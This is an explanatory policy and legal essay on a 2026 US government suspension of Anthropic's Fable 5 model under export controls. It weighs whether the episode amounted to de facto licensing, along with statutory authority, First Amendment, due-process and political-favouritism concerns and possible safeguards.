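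Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 4 August, officials encouraged companies to share models that were nearly ready for release. Officials learn more about what customers will get by testing a nearly finished model, but the developer then has little time to fix any problems they find. On 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

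On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a more public agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) calls the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summarising the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

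The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would not break any law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Was it licensing in all but name?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that no single step amounted to licensing. But it argues that together they did, because they let the president decide what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary, but the company had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models. Lutnick's words also support this view. When the controls ended, he said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios'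 *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

The think tank also calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the June order. That is fair politically, but the order's disclaimer covered only the section on frontier models and did not stop Commerce from using powers it already had under other laws. In his first letter, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement by telling Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving foreigners access.

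Anthropic had released Fable 5 without asking permission, so there was no general deployment licence on 9 June. By the end of the month, two leading developers had each waited for the government to agree before offering their best model to everyone. This arrangement was very close to a deployment licence, but it lacked most of the usual conditions and protections. The table compares it with the licence for an American nuclear reactor.

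| | Reactor licence | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Detailed federal rules | None for AI models | None |
| Application | The owner applies before building | None before release | OpenAI previewed its plans and submitted partners' names |
| Fee | Hourly and annual charges | None for an export licence | None announced |
| Proof | Safety analysis, inspections, exams for operators | Safeguards that CAISI tested | Government testing |
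| Reporting | Fixed deadlines | A promise to give quick notice of serious jailbreaks | No duty announced |
| Reasons | Written and mostly public | A legal citation, without details of the danger | Security concerns, without a published decision |
| Appeal | Hearings, then the courts | Very limited court review | No formal order to appeal against |

Anthropic paid no fee, but it promised to provide the government with staff and significant computing power for testing and joint research. A published fee would be fairer, because every company could see what the others paid and nobody could win favour by offering more.

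Unequal treatment is the most serious complaint. Sexton points out that GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 but stayed on the market. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over the government's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted soon afterwards that Commerce had not explained why it singled out one company.

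None of this proves that officials were punishing Anthropic. They also held back OpenAI's next model, and according to Sacks, Anthropic had refused the kind of request that OpenAI accepted. But even if the government had treated the two companies alike, it could not show this without published criteria.

The best defence of the letter of 12 June is that it was fast. According to Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners a cyber weapon, it made sense to cut off access first and settle the technical argument later. A regulator that had to hold a hearing first might have acted too late. The need for speed could justify the first few days of the suspension, but it is a much weaker reason for keeping the models offline until the end of the month without publishing any evidence, or for deciding on GPT-5.6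 in private before OpenAI had launched it.

It also does not explain why officials were surprised. Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others. Sexton reports that Amazon took its findings to officials who had not taken part in those tests. A licensing law could have made one office responsible for the decision, so an approved company would know which office it had to satisfy.

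### Did Commerce have the authority?

An American agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* finds that a comprehensive licensing system would almost certainly require a new law. Among existing laws, the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from industry, and President Biden relied on it for his 2023 reporting rules. In theory, a president could also use it to reserve scarce chips for developers that met safety conditions, but no president has used the power to allocate goods this way since the Cold War.

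Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion from the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. The power to decide which AI models Americans may use would surely qualify.

Lawyers disagree about whether export law covered the Fable 5 order. The rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks this could plausibly apply to a model's weights. But ordinary customers use the model over the internet and never receive the weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered such remote access. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

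Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that an answer that helped someone build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology, because the rules cover information necessary to develop certain controlled items. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers. The letter also applied to foreigners from every country, although it cited a rule about military intelligence in only a few, including Russia and China.

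The government could reply that giving a foreign company access to a model amounts to releasing it, because the company can then distil it. The Harvard essay concludes that treating access as a release is a "considerable stretch", and draws a comparison with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code, which computers run, to something like the source code, which people can read. Yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code. Centre Law Group, by contrast, describes the government's authority as very broad and its case as persuasive.

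The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Even if the government's reading of export law is right, that law is a poor substitute for a deployment licence. It generally does not cover software that a developer has published for anyone to use, so it would be weakest for open-weight models.

### Is a model speech?

Congress could settle the question of authority with a clear statute, but it cannot override the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that make people get official permission before they speak. Courts have let the government license broadcasters because broadcast frequencies are scarce, and that argument would be hard to apply to AI models.

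Whether a licence for AI models would be a prior restraint depends partly on whether models are speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms, which researchers use to explain ideas to one another, but not its weights. The closest precedent is from the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program without the export licence the government required. A federal court ruled that the program's source code was speech. An appeals panel also ruled for Bernstein but did not extend its reasoning to object code, and its decision never became binding precedent.

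Weights are more like object code, because a person who reads billions of numbers learns almost nothing from them. But lawyers could argue that publishing weights is a way of sharing research, and no court has settled the matter. Even if a court considered weights speech, it might allow limits on what they do. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but still upheld an order barring a magazine from posting it online.

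Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that people create with a model as protected speech, like text written with any other tool, but not to give the model free speech rights of its own. A user who lost access to Fable 5 might therefore have a stronger free speech claim than the model would.

The government can sometimes require permission before speech if it follows strict procedures. Maryland made cinemas submit films to a board of censors, and in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court held that such a board must decide quickly and, if it wants to ban a film, must promptly go to court and prove its case. In 2002 the Court required fewer safeguards for Chicago's park event permits, because the city did not base its decisions on what anyone planned to say.

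Refusing to license a model because it can break into a network by itself looks like a rule about what a machine does, while refusing because it would explain how to grow a dangerous virus looks more like a rule about information. Mark and Scher believe a well-designed licence for releases would survive a legal challenge. They are more doubtful about secrecy rules for AI research, which the government would have to justify by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

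Vague criteria would make any licence easier to challenge. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio city's licences for newspaper boxes on the pavement, because the mayor could refuse one for almost any reason. A publisher who feared a refusal might avoid criticising the mayor. A developer might similarly change a chatbot's political answers to please whoever approves its models. The pressure on ABC over its broadcast licences suggests this worry is realistic.

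### A fair hearing

The Constitution also requires the government to follow a fair procedure before taking away something a person is entitled to, which usually includes a licence. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be at fault. But in 1979 it let Massachusetts immediately suspend the licences of drivers who refused a breath test, because they could get a hearing straight afterwards. An AI law could likewise let a regulator suspend a dangerous model at once, provided the developer got a prompt hearing.

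A developer applying for its first licence has a weaker claim, because it has no licence to lose. Mark and Scher therefore advise Congress to specify what a licence entitles a developer to do and when the entitlement begins. They see little other constitutional danger in this area. They worry more that federal rulemaking is too slow for AI, so that a rule could be out of date by the time it took effect.

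The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before withdrawing the licence, unless the violation was wilful or public health or safety requires faster action. Congress exempted export controls from this requirement and from most ordinary court review. A company can still argue in court that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but that is harder than showing that a decision was unreasonable. Bullock declines to judge whether the Fable 5 order was wise, but considers the lack of due process a serious problem either way.

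### Guarding against political misuse

People on both sides of the dispute accept that the government sometimes needs to stop a release. Anthropic itself wants officials to be able to block unsafe models under a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. The MONITOR Act would give that power a legal basis, but a statute that doesn't limit how officials use the power can also make political interference easier.

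The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration secretly approving the Republican Party as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democrats. Publishing the list of partners and the rules for choosing them would make this much harder. The government may have to keep some tests secret because attackers could learn from them, but it could still publish which abilities it tests for and a summary of its reasons.

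More specific criteria would also help. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on added capability, because weaker models could do the same work. Officials who disagreed would at least have to say which score was wrong. But a regulator should set the final scale, because the companies would gain from making most jailbreaks look minor.

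Sexton wants any decision to block a release to be time-limited and, where possible, reversible. Suppose a law let the government suspend a model for seven days, after which it had to persuade a judge to extend the order. The government could have stopped Fable 5 just as fast on 12 June, but by 19 June it would have had to show its evidence, in a closed courtroom if necessary. A judge who knows little about hacking might defer to the officials, so the court would need its own technical advisers.

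The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override a decision. This is a weak protection against a president, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can normally undo an executive decision only by passing a law. The president could veto the bill, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

Another way to limit the president's influence is to let private auditors judge the models. But under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would report it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary would decide whether to suspend the model. Sexton points out that this leaves the most important decision open to politics. It could also leave a dangerous model on the market if the secretary did not want to embarrass a friendly company.

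An independent commission would make favouritism harder if its members came from both parties, served staggered fixed terms, and could be dismissed only for misconduct. But Trump has already dismissed a member of the nuclear commission, and the FCC pursued ABC even though it is a commission. Even if Congress creates a commission, it should therefore also give companies a quick route to court, since it was a judge who granted ABC relief.
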